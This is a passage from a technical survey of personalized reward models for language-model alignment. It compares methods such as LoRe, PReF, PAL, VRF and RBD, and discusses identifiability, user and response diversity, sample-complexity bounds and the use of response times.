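where W holds everyone's weights, each column of $\Phi$ holds the K score differences for one pair of responses, and $\sigma$ applies to each entry separately. If the probabilities were known, applying the inverse of $\sigma$ would recover the table $W\Phi$, and standard matrix factorisation could split it. The actual data are ones and zeros, with most entries missing.

PReF nonetheless applies singular value decomposition (SVD) to the table of choices, treating it as a noisy version of the table of probabilities. SVD writes a table as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by how much of the table each accounts for. Within a pattern, each row and each column has a score, and each entry is the product of its row's score and its column's score. For example, if two people choose the first response in pairs 1 and 2 and the second response in pairs 3 and 4, while two others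 do the opposite, and the choices are coded as +1 and −1, then a single pattern with scores (1, 1, −1, −1) for both the people and the pairs reproduces all sixteen entries. PReF uses the first K patterns as starting values for the weights and scores, so in this example the two groups start with weights of opposite sign.

The second step refines these values by maximising the likelihood of the recorded choices, with a neural network that computes the scores from the text. Shenfeld and colleagues found that either the weights or the scores tended to become very large, so they added a penalty on the squared size of each person's weights. This penalty alone doesn't fix the scale, because halving every weight and doubling every score reduces the penalty without changing the predictions, so only limits on the network or on the length of training stop the scores from growing.

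The SVD initialization depends on different people having judged the same pairs. If no two people share a pair and missing entries are filled with zeros, no two rows of the table have nonzero entries in the same column. With choices coded as +1 and −1, the first K patterns are then the choices of the K people who made the most comparisons. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore assume a dataset in which several people judge each prompt. PRISM does not provide this because its participants had separate conversations.

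Eldagla and colleagues also found that results were sensitive to starting values. Changing only the random start moved validation accuracy by about 0.03, whereas changing the penalties moved it by about 0.001. They therefore gave every configuration the same start, so that the search would not select a configuration because of a lucky start. They also scaled V so that the initial margins had a standard deviation of 1. With 4,096 entries in each embedding, an unscaled start can produce margins so large that $\sigma$ is nearly flat and the gradients vanish.

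Some apparent instability came from stopping too early. After 1,500 steps, the population directions (the direction everyone shares) from ten random starts had an average cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means identical, and looked like several distinct solutions. After 10,000 steps, the similarity was 0.9999. This result covers only the shared direction in a model with penalties, so it doesn't show that LoRe's individual columns would converge in the same way.

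### Other places to put the shared structure

PAL, the method of Chen and colleagues, exists in two variants, both of which Bose and colleagues describe in the notation of LoRe. In PAL-A the shared structure is a set of K prototype points, the columns of a matrix Q, and each person's ideal point is a mixture of them, $Qw_u$, under the simplex constraint. A small neural network $f$ maps responses and ideal points into a common space, and a response's reward falls with its squared distance from the ideal point:

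$$r_u(x,y) = -\,\big\| f(e(x,y)) - f(Qw_u)\big\|^2$$

This can represent the person who prefers medium-length answers, whom a linear basis handles poorly. If one dimension of the space measures length, the reward peaks at the person's ideal length and falls on both sides. Expanding the square shows how close PAL-A still is to a linear basis:

$$r_u(x,y) = -\|f(e(x,y))\|^2 + 2\, f(Qw_u)\cdot f(e(x,y)) - \|f(Qw_u)\|^2$$

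The first term is the same for every person, so it acts as a population part of the reward. The middle term is a dot product of personal numbers with shared scores. The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels in comparisons. Unlike in LoRe, everyone has the same weight on the first term, and a person's numbers in the middle term depend on $w_u$ through a neural network.

PAL-B lets the ideal point depend on the prompt and replaces distance with a dot product:

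$$r_u(x,y) = w_u \cdot G(e(x))^\top f(e(y))$$

Here one network, $G$, maps the prompt to K vectors, and another, $f$, processes the response. Multiplying their outputs gives K scores, which are combined using a person's weights as usual. Because the vectors depend on the prompt, the same direction can measure brevity in answers about code and warmth in answers about bereavement, even though a person's weights stay the same.

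The networks make PAL much larger than LoRe. With K = 5 and the 643 seen users in Bose and colleagues' version of PRISM, LoRe has about 24,000 trainable parameters, while PAL, with two network layers on the same embeddings, has about 2.4 million. Barreto and colleagues (2025) keep the linear form. They learn shared scores, which they call reward features, and combine them using each person's weights.

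Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, put the shared structure inside the language model. Their method builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to retrain a large model cheaply. LoRA leaves a weight matrix of the model unchanged and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, which contain far fewer numbers. In the version of Liu and colleagues, the change for person $u$ is

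$$\Delta\Theta_u = B\,W_u$$

where everyone shares B and each person has their own $W_u$. The columns of B are directions in which the matrix's outputs may change, and $W_u$ determines how they change for that person. People's rewards no longer have to be weighted sums of the same K scores, because the adapted models can process the text differently.

This flexibility requires far more data from each person. Liu and colleagues use a rank of 32, so $W_u$ has 131,072 entries for a matrix with 4,096 columns, and they adapt two matrices in every attention layer. In their theoretical bound on the number of comparisons needed per person, the part for learning B shrinks as more people join, but the part for learning $W_u$ does not. Their experiment used the five workers with the most comparisons in Reddit TL;DR, each with 5,373 training comparisons.

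Because the model is so flexible, the starting point again affected the results. One version trained the shared and personal matrices together from the beginning. The other two first trained a single adapter for everybody, for either 0.3 or 2 of the 3 passes through the data, and then gave each person a copy of the personal part to continue training. The short common phase gave the best accuracy with the language model Llama-3 8B, at 74.65%, compared with 73.25% for the best competing method. The long one was best with the older GPT-J 6B, at 66.93% compared with 66.13%. Starting from what people have in common seems to help here, but the margins are small and the test covered only five prolific workers.

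### Computing weights from comparisons

LoRe, PReF and PAL treat each person's weights as free parameters, which only that person's comparisons adjust directly. Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), by Lee and colleagues, instead trains a network to compute a person's weights from their comparisons. Because this network learns from everyone's data, it can capture what a particular kind of choice usually implies about a person.

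In training, VRF splits each person's comparisons into a reference set, from which it infers the weights, and a target set, on which it measures the loss. In PRISM, these sets average 3.0 and 6.1 comparisons. For each reference comparison, an encoder network takes the average and the difference of the two response embeddings and returns a Gaussian distribution in a 64-dimensional preference space. The mean estimates the person's position in that space, and the variance measures the uncertainty of the estimate. VRF then multiplies the Gaussians, which averages their means weighted by precision (one divided by the variance). In one dimension, a mean of 0 with variance 1 and a mean of 3 with variance 0.5 combine to a mean of 2 with variance 0.33. Each additional comparison reduces the variance, even when the comparisons contradict each other.

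Each of the K preference directions also has a Gaussian in this space, whose mean and variance VRF learns. The person's weights depend on the squared Wasserstein distance between their Gaussian and each of these. For Gaussians of this simple kind, it is

$$d_{u,k} = \tfrac{1}{64}\left(\|\mu_u-\mu_k\|^2 + \|s_u-s_k\|^2\right), \qquad w_{u,k} = \frac{e^{-d_{u,k}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-d_{u,j}/\tau}}$$

where $\mu$ is a mean, $s$ is a vector of standard deviations, and $\tau$ controls how sharply weight concentrates on the nearest direction. With distances of 0.1 and 0.3, the weights are (0.88, 0.12) at $\tau = 0.1$ and (0.55, 0.45) at $\tau = 1$.

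The second term, which Lee and colleagues present as the way uncertainty enters the weights, affects them only when the directions have different standard deviations. In that case, an uncertain person's weights shift towards the directions with similarly wide Gaussians. If all the directions have the same standard deviations, the term is the same for every $k$ and cancels, so a very uncertain person gets the same weights as a certain person with the same mean. Greater uncertainty therefore doesn't necessarily make a person's weights more even.

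Uncertainty enters a second time in the loss. Let $\Delta\phi_k$ be the difference between the chosen and the rejected response on the $k$-th score. VRF computes the weighted mean and the weighted variance of these differences,

$$m = \sum_k w_{u,k}\,\Delta\phi_k, \qquad v = \sum_k w_{u,k}\,(\Delta\phi_k - m)^2$$

and replaces the usual loss $-\log\sigma(m)$ with

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$$

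When the directions give very different score differences for a comparison, $v$ is large. This moves the predicted probability towards 0.5 and reduces the comparison's influence on the fit. In the flight example, the two directions give score differences of 2 and −1 between A and B. For the person with weights (0.5, 0.5), $m = 0.5$ and $v = 2.25$, so the predicted probability of choosing A falls from 0.62 to 0.59. For the person with weights (1, 0), $v = 0$, so the probability stays at 0.88.

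The variance $v$ measures how much the directions disagree, not how uncertain the model is about the person. Someone known to care equally about brevity and warmth gets the same reduction as someone the model knows nothing about. The formula fits better if we read the weights as probabilities that the person belongs to each of K types. A type model would predict $0.5\,\sigma(2) + 0.5\,\sigma(-1) = 0.57$, close to VRF's 0.59. Because the denominator never changes which response the model ranks higher, VRF ranks responses like a combination of directions, but its training loss treats the weights almost like the probabilities in a type model.

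Two further terms complete the objective. One pulls each person's Gaussian towards the mixture of the K Gaussians for the directions, so that people stay in the region that the basis covers. The other is a separation penalty:

$$\sum_{i<j} \max\big(0,\; c - d_{i,j}\big)$$

where $d_{i,j}$ is the squared Wasserstein distance between directions $i$ and $j$. Two directions closer than the threshold $c$ add to the loss and push each other apart, and beyond the threshold the penalty is zero. This counters the tendency of identical columns to stay identical. It acts on the Gaussians rather than on the scores, so it guarantees that different people can get different weights but not that the K scores measure different things.

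Lee and colleagues removed or replaced the components one at a time. On the most diverse simulated population in PersonalLLM, overall accuracy changed as follows:

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full VRF | 95.3 |
| Simple average in place of the product of Gaussians | 94.9 |
| No pull towards the mixture | 93.3 |
| Ordinary loss in place of the variance-attenuated one | 92.6 |
| No separation penalty | 91.7 |
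| Pull towards one standard Gaussian in place of the mixture | 91.7 |
| Pooled reward model | 90.4 |

On PersonalLLM, VRF beats the pooled model by 4.9 points, but by only 1.3 without the separation penalty. On PRISM, removing the penalty reduced accuracy from 61.8% to 58.2%, below the pooled model's 60.1%. Keeping the directions apart is clearly important to VRF, but the table doesn't show how much of the gain each component contributes. The losses from changing one component at a time on PersonalLLM add up to 12.3 points, two and a half times the gain, so the components must depend on each other. For instance, pulling everyone's weights towards a single Gaussian lowers accuracy more than not pulling them at all.

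### Separating the shared part from the personal part

In LoRe, a direction that everyone likes and a direction that divides people are both just columns of V, and a person's weights mix the two. Eldagla and colleagues split the weights explicitly in Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD):

$$w_u = \bar w + \delta_u$$

The vector $\bar w$ is common to everyone, and $\delta_u$ is person $u$'s deviation from it. The population direction is $V\bar w$, and setting every $\delta_u$ to zero turns the fitted model into a single reward for everybody.

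RBD minimises

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_u\sum_{\Delta\in D_u}\log\!\big(1+e^{-(\bar w+\delta_u)\cdot V^\top\Delta}\big) \;+\; \lambda_{\text{pop}}\|V\bar w\|^2 \;+\; \frac{\lambda_\delta}{N}\sum_u\|V\delta_u\|^2$$

where $|D|$ is the total number of comparisons and N the number of people. The first term is the logistic loss averaged over all comparisons. The other two are ridge penalties, which make large values costly. One limits the size of the population direction, and the other limits how far people's directions depart from it. Both apply to products such as $V\delta_u$, so the fit can't evade them by shrinking the weights and enlarging V, as it can evade PReF's penalty.

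The penalties also determine how preferences are split between the population direction $\bar w$ and the personal deviations. The choices alone don't determine this split, because adding the same vector to everyone's deviation and subtracting it from $\bar w$ leaves every prediction unchanged. At the minimum, the average deviation equals $\bar w$ multiplied by $\lambda_{\text{pop}}/\lambda_\delta$. Eldagla and colleagues selected $\lambda_{\text{pop}} = 0.01$ and $\lambda_\delta = 10$, which makes the average deviation a thousandth of $\bar w$, so nearly everything people have in common ends up in $\bar w$.

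The value of 10 was the heaviest penalty tried, so the validation results were no evidence that people needed more freedom to differ. This is weak support for a heavy penalty, since accuracy differed so little between settings. There is clearer evidence that some penalty is needed. On comparisons by 200 people in Community Alignment, LoRe without its optional penalty predicted 99.5% of the training choices but only 61% of the held-out ones, while RBD predicted 72.5% and 67%. LoRe had enough parameters to memorise the training set, since a basis with K = 8 has 32,768 entries in V alone and the set held only about 27,000 comparisons.

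| Method | Shared by everyone | Personal part | Can personal weights be negative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | K directions | K weights | No |
| PReF | Network that gives K scores | K weights | Yes |
| PAL-A | K prototypes and a network | K mixture weights | No |
| PAL-B | Networks that give K scores for each prompt | K weights | No |
| Shared low-rank adaptation | One thin matrix in each weight update | The other thin matrix | Yes |
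| VRF | K scores, K Gaussians and an encoder | K weights computed by the encoder | No |
| RBD | K directions and $\bar w$ | K deviations | Yes |

### Signed weights or simplex weights

Signed and simplex weights differ most clearly when K = 1. The simplex constraint forces each person's single weight to be 1, so LoRe with one direction is a pooled model. With signed weights, one person can have a weight of +1 on a direction $v$ and another −1, so they disagree about every comparison that $v$ affects.

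Eldagla and colleagues demonstrated this with 60 simulated personas, each assigned likes and dislikes among ten stylistic concepts. All the personas judged responses from the same pool, and at least two personas disagreed about which response was better in 37% of the distinct pairs. With K = 1, RBD predicted held-out choices with an accuracy of 0.89, while LoRe's accuracy was 0.51, about chance. With K = 2, LoRe also reached 0.89.

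The second column lets LoRe learn both $v$ and $-v$. A person with weights $(a, 1-a)$ on these two columns has the reward direction

$$a\,v + (1-a)(-v) = (2a-1)\,v$$

which runs from $-v$ to $v$ as $a$ goes from 0 to 1. Since V is free to grow, $v$ can be long enough to represent even the most decided person.

Simplex weights on two columns give $a v_1 + (1-a)v_2 = v_2 + a(v_1 - v_2)$. Everyone shares the starting direction $v_2$, and people differ only in how far they move along $v_1 - v_2$. Similarly, K columns under the simplex constraint provide one common direction and at most K − 1 ways for people to differ. The constraint therefore requires only one extra column in total, rather than an opposite for every direction. For example, two directions and their opposites would take four columns, but three columns pointing 120° apart in the same plane can also produce every direction in it.

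Losing one column matters a great deal at K = 1 and little at K = 10, so comparing signed and simplex methods at the same small K can exaggerate the difference between them. Testing on the personas also favours signed weights, because the personas were designed to have strongly opposed tastes. If nearly everyone likes warmth and people differ only in how much, non-negative weights on a warmth direction lose very little.

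Simplex weights are safer than signed weights because they make a person's reward direction a weighted average of the columns of V, so a few unusual choices can't push it outside the range those columns cover. Signed weights can reverse the direction. With K = 1, a person whose total weight is negative gets the opposite of the population's prediction on every comparison. This happened in 13 of the 1,000 individual fits that Eldagla and colleagues ran on Community Alignment, too few to noticeably affect overall accuracy. LoRe's overfitting on the same dataset shows that a penalty is still needed with simplex weights, because the constraint doesn't stop V from memorising the training data.

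Signed weights also make the individual columns harder to interpret, because the basis can be rotated without changing any prediction.

### Whose comparisons count most

The way the loss is normalized determines how much influence people who made many comparisons have. LoRe and VRF first average the loss over each person's comparisons, so everyone has the same total influence. PReF and RBD sum or average the loss over all comparisons together, so each person's influence is proportional to the number they made. Suppose one person made 1,000 comparisons and another made 10. Treating all comparisons equally gives the first person 99% of the influence. Averaging within each person gives them half each, so each of the second person's comparisons counts 100 times as much as each of the first person's.

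If the weights aren't penalised, the choice between counting every comparison equally (pooling) and counting every person equally affects only the shared directions, V. This is because once V is fixed, multiplying all of a person's losses by the same number doesn't change which weights minimise them. When K is too small to represent everyone, pooling can produce directions that mainly capture distinctions that matter to prolific contributors. If the model could represent everyone exactly, both methods would find the right rewards given unlimited data from each person.

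Giving each person equal influence makes the estimates noisier when data are limited. If the two people agree about something the basis needs to learn, an estimate that gives each of them half the influence is about as noisy as one from 40 equally weighted comparisons, although the data contain 1,010. Bose and colleagues call their objective maximum likelihood, but when people made different numbers of comparisons, only the pooled version weights the evidence as maximum likelihood does.

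Much of the published evidence comes from experiments that use the same amount of data from each person, so the issue doesn't arise. Bose and colleagues kept Reddit TL;DR workers who had about 4,000 comparisons each on average, but trained on either 100 or 150 from each seen user, which makes the two versions of the loss equivalent. Liu and colleagues cut every worker's record to the length of the shortest. A company training on feedback from its users would have to either discard most of the data or decide how much its heaviest users should count.

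The choice between pooling the loss over all comparisons and averaging it within each person first matters more when the objective penalises personal deviations. RBD penalises everyone's deviation equally, but a person with more comparisons contributes more to the pooled loss, so the penalty restrains them less. As a rough illustration, suppose the penalty is strong enough to halve the deviation of someone with 20 comparisons. Someone with 5 comparisons will then keep 20% of their estimated deviation, and someone with 200 will keep 91%. People with few comparisons therefore stay close to the population direction, while people with many can move further from it. If the loss were averaged within each person first, the same penalty would shrink all three deviations by the same proportion.

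## When does the data determine the basis?

Many different bases can predict the same choices equally well. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine its value. The individual preference directions are not identifiable from choices alone. The subspace they span and each person's reward are identifiable, but only if the people and responses in the data vary enough.

### Rotating the basis

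Take any invertible K × K matrix R, replace V with VR, and replace each person's weights $w_u$ with $R^{-1}w_u$. Then

$$(VR)(R^{-1}w_u) = Vw_u$$

so nobody's reward changes, as Eldagla and colleagues point out for their model with signed weights. This change is loosely known as a rotation, although R may also stretch or skew the directions.

In the example with the cancelled flight, let

$$R = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad R^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & -0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

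The new directions are brevity plus warmth and brevity minus warmth.

| | Brevity, warmth | Sum, difference |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of response A | (2, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Scores of response B | (0, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Weights of a person who cares only about brevity | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Weights of a person who cares only about warmth | (0, 1) | (0.5, −0.5) |

The person who cares only about warmth still gives A a reward of $0.5 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 2 = 0$ and B a reward of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1$. No number of comparisons can distinguish the two bases. Anyone who wants to name the directions first has to choose among these rotations. To check whether two fits agree, a researcher should compare the subspaces or each person's reward direction $Vw_u$, because the columns of $V$ can differ even when the fits are equivalent.

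Restrictions on the weights remove only some of this freedom. RBD penalises products such as $V\delta_u$, which a rotation leaves unchanged, so its penalty removes none. PReF penalises the squared size of the weights, which discourages some stretching, but the penalty stays the same when R preserves lengths. A researcher can also fix the columns by convention, requiring them to be perpendicular and of unit length, and the weights to be uncorrelated across people. Unless two directions are equally important, this determines every column up to its sign and order. But brevity and warmth will then appear as separate columns only if they are perpendicular in the embedding space and uncorrelated in the population.

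The simplex constraint alone doesn't make the basis identifiable, although Eldagla and colleagues write that dropping it loses identifiability. The constraint requires each person's reward direction to lie between the columns of V, but columns that are further apart can enclose the same directions. For example, replace the columns $v_1$ and $v_2$ with $2v_1 - v_2$ and $2v_2 - v_1$. A person with weights (1, 0) now has weights (2/3, 1/3), and a person with weights (0, 1) now has (1/3, 2/3). The weights are still valid and the predictions are the same, but the brevity column now also penalises warmth. To single out the original columns, a researcher would have to prefer the tightest possible set, and the data would have to include, for each original column, someone who cares only about that direction.

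### Why people must differ

Rotating the basis does not affect predictions because it preserves everyone's reward, including that of people who arrive later. Predictions can be wrong, however, if the data leave part of the subspace undetermined. Suppose a basis with K = 2 is fitted to two people with weights (1, 0) and (2, 0). Both care only about brevity, and the second chooses more consistently. Any other column could replace the warmth column without changing either person's reward. A newcomer who cares only about warmth, with weights (0, 1), would then get rewards from an arbitrary column.

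The second-moment matrix of the weights shows which directions the data can determine. Suppose a fit gets the K scores of a response wrong by a vector $g$. Person $u$'s reward is then wrong by $w_u \cdot g$, and the mean squared error over N people is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_u (w_u\cdot g)^2 = g^\top G\, g, \qquad G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_u w_u w_u^\top$$

For the two people above,

$$G = \begin{pmatrix}2.5 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

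An error of one point in brevity gives a mean squared error of 2.5. An error of any size in warmth gives zero, so no choice that these two people make can reveal it. If a third person with weights (0, 1) joins, the matrix becomes

$$G = \begin{pmatrix}5/3 & 0\\ 0 & 1/3\end{pmatrix}$$

and an error of one point in warmth now gives 1/3. More comparisons from the first two people would not have helped, and neither would a third person with weights (3, 0).

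The same problem arises if everyone cares about both qualities in the same proportion. With weights (1, 1) and (2, 2), the data determine the sum of the two scores, but an error that adds a point to brevity and takes one from warmth leaves everyone's total unchanged. Even a direction that the data determine in principle can be hard to learn. If one person in a hundred has weights (0, 1) and the rest have (1, 0), the entry for warmth is only 0.01, and a penalty or a little noise can easily obscure that direction.

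### Kang's user-diversity condition

Kang asks how diverse users must be for a system to keep choosing the right responses for them. He applies the shared-basis model to a finite set of users, and each round pairs a random user with a random prompt. He measures failure by regret, the reward a user loses when the system returns the response the fitted model ranks first instead of the one the user would like best.

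The true scores and weights belong to a known class of candidate models. Let $p$ be the true model and $q$ another candidate. Let $g$ be the difference between their shared scores for a response, after subtracting from each score its average over the responses of the original language model $\pi_0$. Let $G_p$ be the second-moment matrix of the users' true weights. The condition holds if there is some fixed $c > 0$ such that

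$$\mathbb{E}\big[g^\top G_p\, g\big] \ge c$$

for every possible truth $p$ and every candidate $q$ that gives all users nearly the same weights as $p$ but causes positive regret. "Nearly" means within some small distance, which may be as small as necessary.

The users' weights therefore need to cover only those errors in the shared scores that would change the top response for some of these users. The two people who care only about brevity can satisfy this condition, because an error in the warmth score affects neither of them. Kang also proves a simpler sufficient condition, that $G_p$ has full rank for every candidate, so that the users' weights span all K directions. The same two people fail this stronger condition. Because regret is averaged over the existing users, the weaker condition guarantees nothing for a new user who cares about warmth.

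The theorems also require two assumptions about the class of candidates. The first is technical: parameters must be bounded and rewards must vary continuously. The second is a reward gap. Under every candidate model, the reward of each user's favourite response must be at least a fixed amount higher than that of any other response $\pi_0$ could write. With these assumptions, Kang proves three results.

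- If the condition holds, a greedy learner has bounded regret, meaning that its total regret never exceeds a fixed limit, however long it runs. This learner refits the model after every comparison and samples responses from the reward-tilted language model, without deliberately trying responses to gain information.
- If the condition fails, the total regret of every learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, in the worst case over the candidates.
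- With a fixed dataset of responses from $\pi_0$, the number of comparisons needed to bring expected regret below $\varepsilon$ grows as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Each tenfold reduction in regret costs the same number of extra comparisons.

The result for fixed datasets does not assume user diversity, which raises a problem for the other two results. Suppose a learner always samples its responses from $\pi_0$ and refits after each comparison. By the fixed-dataset result, its expected regret shrinks exponentially from round to round, so its total regret is bounded whether or not the users are diverse. But the logarithmic lower bound should also apply to this learner. Both results can be true only if the diversity condition never fails when the reward gap and the technical assumption hold. Those two assumptions would then explain what Kang attributes to diversity. This is plausible, because each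 existing user keeps supplying comparisons, which eventually expose any error that matters to that user. Diversity still matters for new users, and for how much one person's comparisons help with another's.

The reward gap is a strong assumption. A language model can write two responses that differ by a comma, and their rewards will be almost equal. Kang defends treating such responses as equivalent, since people's choices between them are unreliable. This defence doesn't cover people who are nearly indifferent between two clearly different responses. In the flight example with only A and B available, a person with simplex weights $(a, 1-a)$ gives A a lead of $2a - (1-a) = 3a - 1$. A minimum gap of 0.5 excludes everyone with $a$ between 0.17 and 0.5. Every further prompt can exclude another range of weights. No continuous range of weights can satisfy the assumption if it includes people with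 different favourites, because the two responses tie somewhere between them.

Kang's main simulation had ten users and ten directions, with 100 prompts and 100 candidate responses per user. In three runs of 400,000 comparisons each, with different steering strengths, total regret reached about 38,000 to 41,000 in the first half and rose by less than 1% in the second. This fits the prediction of bounded regret, but learning was slow. In the run that settled soonest, the last mistake came in round 102,781, after about 10,000 comparisons per user, whereas the average PRISM participant supplied fewer than thirty. The simulation also guaranteed a gap of at least 1 between each user's best two responses. In a second simulation, with fixed datasets and 10, 50 or 100 users, regret fell roughly exponentially as the number of comparisons grew. The smallest eigenvalue of $G$, which is zero if any direction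 is missing, was positive in every simulated population, so neither simulation tested a population that lacked diversity.

### How many comparisons the theory requires

Identifiability is about whether unlimited data would determine the basis. Other theorems bound the error when the number of comparisons is limited, and they show how much of it comes from estimating the shared basis and how much from estimating each person's weights.

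Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, analyse the variant in which each person has an ideal point, with a linear map in place of the neural network. Suppose N people make $m$ comparisons each, embeddings have D entries, and there are K prototypes. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the excess error on new comparisons by the same people is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2 + KD + KN}{Nm}}$$

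The terms $D^2$ and $KD$ come from learning what everyone shares, and the comparisons needed for this are spread across the whole population. The term $KN$ comes from learning K weights for each person. Once N is on the order of $D^2$, the bound simplifies to $\sqrt{K/m}$, so each person needs on the order of K comparisons. The earlier result without prototypes required on the order of D comparisons per person.

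With 4,096-entry embeddings, $D^2$ is about 17 million. In a dataset of 1,500 people, the size of PRISM, that is about 11,000 shared parameters per person, compared with 5 weights per person if K = 5. Nearly all of the shared parameters are used to learn how to measure distance in the embedding space. A plain linear basis doesn't need to learn this, so it has only KD shared parameters, or about 14 per person. These figures show only the rough scale, and PAL may do much better in practice because the theorem gives an upper limit.

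For unseen users, the bound is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2 + DK^2}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{m}}$$

A newcomer's own comparisons reduce only the second term, so they cannot compensate for having too few seen users to determine the shared part. The bound is an average over newcomers from the same population as the seen users, so it barely changes if the basis omits a direction that one person in a thousand cares about. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of prototypes won't generalise to people whose preferences lie outside the region between those prototypes. Their theorems assume that the responses in each comparison point in uniformly random directions in the embedding space, but a language model's responses to one prompt are far less varied.

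Liu and colleagues bound the error in the subspace itself, as an angle between the learned subspace and the best one of the same rank. For a $d_1 \times d_2$ weight matrix and rank K, the number of comparisons per person grows in proportion to these quantities:

| Method | Cost per person | With $d_1 = d_2 = 4{,}096$, K = 32 and 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the whole matrix | $d_1 d_2$ | 16.8 million |
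| A separate adapter for each person | $K(d_1 + d_2)$ | 262,000 |
| An adapter with a shared part | $K(d_1/N + d_2)$ | 131,000 |

For a square matrix, sharing can therefore save at most half of what separate adapters require. A linear basis saves much more because each person has one column of weights instead of 4,096, which reduces the last formula to $K(d_1/N + 1)$, or about 160.

The bound on the angle worsens as the weakest of the K shared directions becomes less important to people. In a linear basis with perpendicular columns of unit length, the smallest eigenvalue of $G$ measures this importance. It is 0 for the two people who care only about brevity and 1/3 after the third joins. Liu and colleagues describe a high value as similarity among users, but in the linear case, identical people give a value of zero whenever K is more than 1. The bound is best when people vary substantially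 along all K directions and hardly at all along any others. Any part of their preferences outside the K directions causes an error that more data cannot remove. This error grows with the fourth root of the omitted part's average squared size, so even an average squared size of 0.0001 contributes about 0.1, before constants.

### Why responses must differ

If two responses are equally warm, a choice between them does not show how much the person values warmth. If every comparison in a dataset is between equally warm responses, the data cannot determine the warmth direction, however diverse the people are.

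Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary data collection has this problem. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice or writing help, and chose among four responses. Three were hand-edited to represent the two ends and the middle of a scale of values, and the fourth was a language model's default answer. The analysis used two scales from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

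In every country, most people scored near the middle, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four combinations. Some of this spread must be noise, since each person's position is based on only about fourteen choices across both scales. The language models varied much less. When 21 of them answered the same prompts in English, almost all their scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people had scores at least as high as the lowest model scores on both scales.

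Most preference datasets sample their candidate responses independently from one or more language models. Averaged over the models, four such samples included at least one response with traditional values in only 15% of cases and at least one with survival values in 30%. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, did not reliably increase the range of values.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely. They ask a single model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values". Although the prompt doesn't name any values, coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values. They then tried to train language models to favour each end of each scale. Four standard methods struggled with PRISM's original responses, although these came from 21 models.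 All four did much better with negatively correlated responses from one model.

Community Alignment applies this sampling to real annotators in the same five countries. It also addresses other gaps in the data. Many annotators took part in several conversations, which helps to determine their weights, and at least ten people judged some of the same sets of responses, which allows direct comparisons between them. Annotators explained 44% of their annotations in their own words. Varied responses are necessary but not sufficient. Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable gain from personal weights on this dataset, as a later section discusses.

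Instructions to annotators can also hide disagreement. Chen and colleagues note that many datasets come with strict rubrics for what counts as a good response. Annotators who follow a rubric apply its criteria instead of their own preferences, so a single reward may fit their choices well even if they would disagree as users.

### Anonymous and single comparisons

A dataset must also record who made each comparison. Suppose half of a population has weights (1, 1) on brevity and warmth, and the other half has (−1, −1). In another population, the halves have weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1). For any pair of responses, the two halves of each population have opposite reward differences, so each response wins 50% of the time. The first population needs a basis with the direction brevity plus warmth, and the second needs one with brevity minus warmth, but their anonymous comparisons have the same distribution.

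Two comparisons per person would distinguish the two populations. In the first, people who choose the brief response over the long one tend to choose the warm response over the cold one, while in the second they tend to choose the cold one. A basis depends on such correlations between one person's choices. If each person makes only one comparison, there are no correlations to observe, so recording who made each comparison doesn't help.

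Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices between two responses to a single question reveal only the average preference. An even split can therefore come from random choices, a divided population, as in an earlier example, or people who would rather not choose. These cases call for different treatment. A developer might average out the noise, personalise for the divided population, and ask the undecided people for more information.

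Asking the same people twice not only tells a divided population from an indifferent one but also measures the lasting disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues express this as a variance $\tau$ between people and prove that

$$\frac{\tau}{2} = P(\text{two people disagree}) - P(\text{one person gives two different answers})$$

In the earlier population, 60% of people have a reward difference of +2 and 40% have −2. Two random people disagree 49% of the time, while one person asked the same question twice gives different answers 21% of the time. The 28-percentage-point difference is due to lasting disagreement between people. If everyone had the same reward, the two rates would be equal. Repeated questions can't reveal how many people would rather not choose. Measuring that requires an option to abstain.

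The formula assumes that a person's two answers to the same question are independent given their stable preference. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it will make a random choice look like a stable preference, so the repeated question should come much later or in a disguised form. Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on synthetic data that satisfied their assumptions.

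### What response times can recover

When comparisons are anonymous, response times provide more information. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological model of quick decisions. The model treats a decision as a random walk with drift $v$, the person's reward for A minus their reward for B. The person chooses A if the walk reaches $+b$ first and B if it reaches $-b$ first. The probability of choosing A is $\sigma(2bv)$, which is the Bradley–Terry model with a scale factor of $2b$. Stronger preferences produce faster and more consistent decisions.

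Response times can distinguish two of the earlier populations that produce identical anonymous comparisons. In the first, 60% of people have a Bradley–Terry reward difference of +2 and 40% have −4. In the second, everyone has +0.14. With $b = 1$, people in the second population take 1.00 unit of time on average, whichever response they choose. In the first, those who choose A take 0.76 units on average and those who choose B take 0.53. The faster choices of B show that its supporters have stronger preferences, and the mean reward difference in this population favours B.

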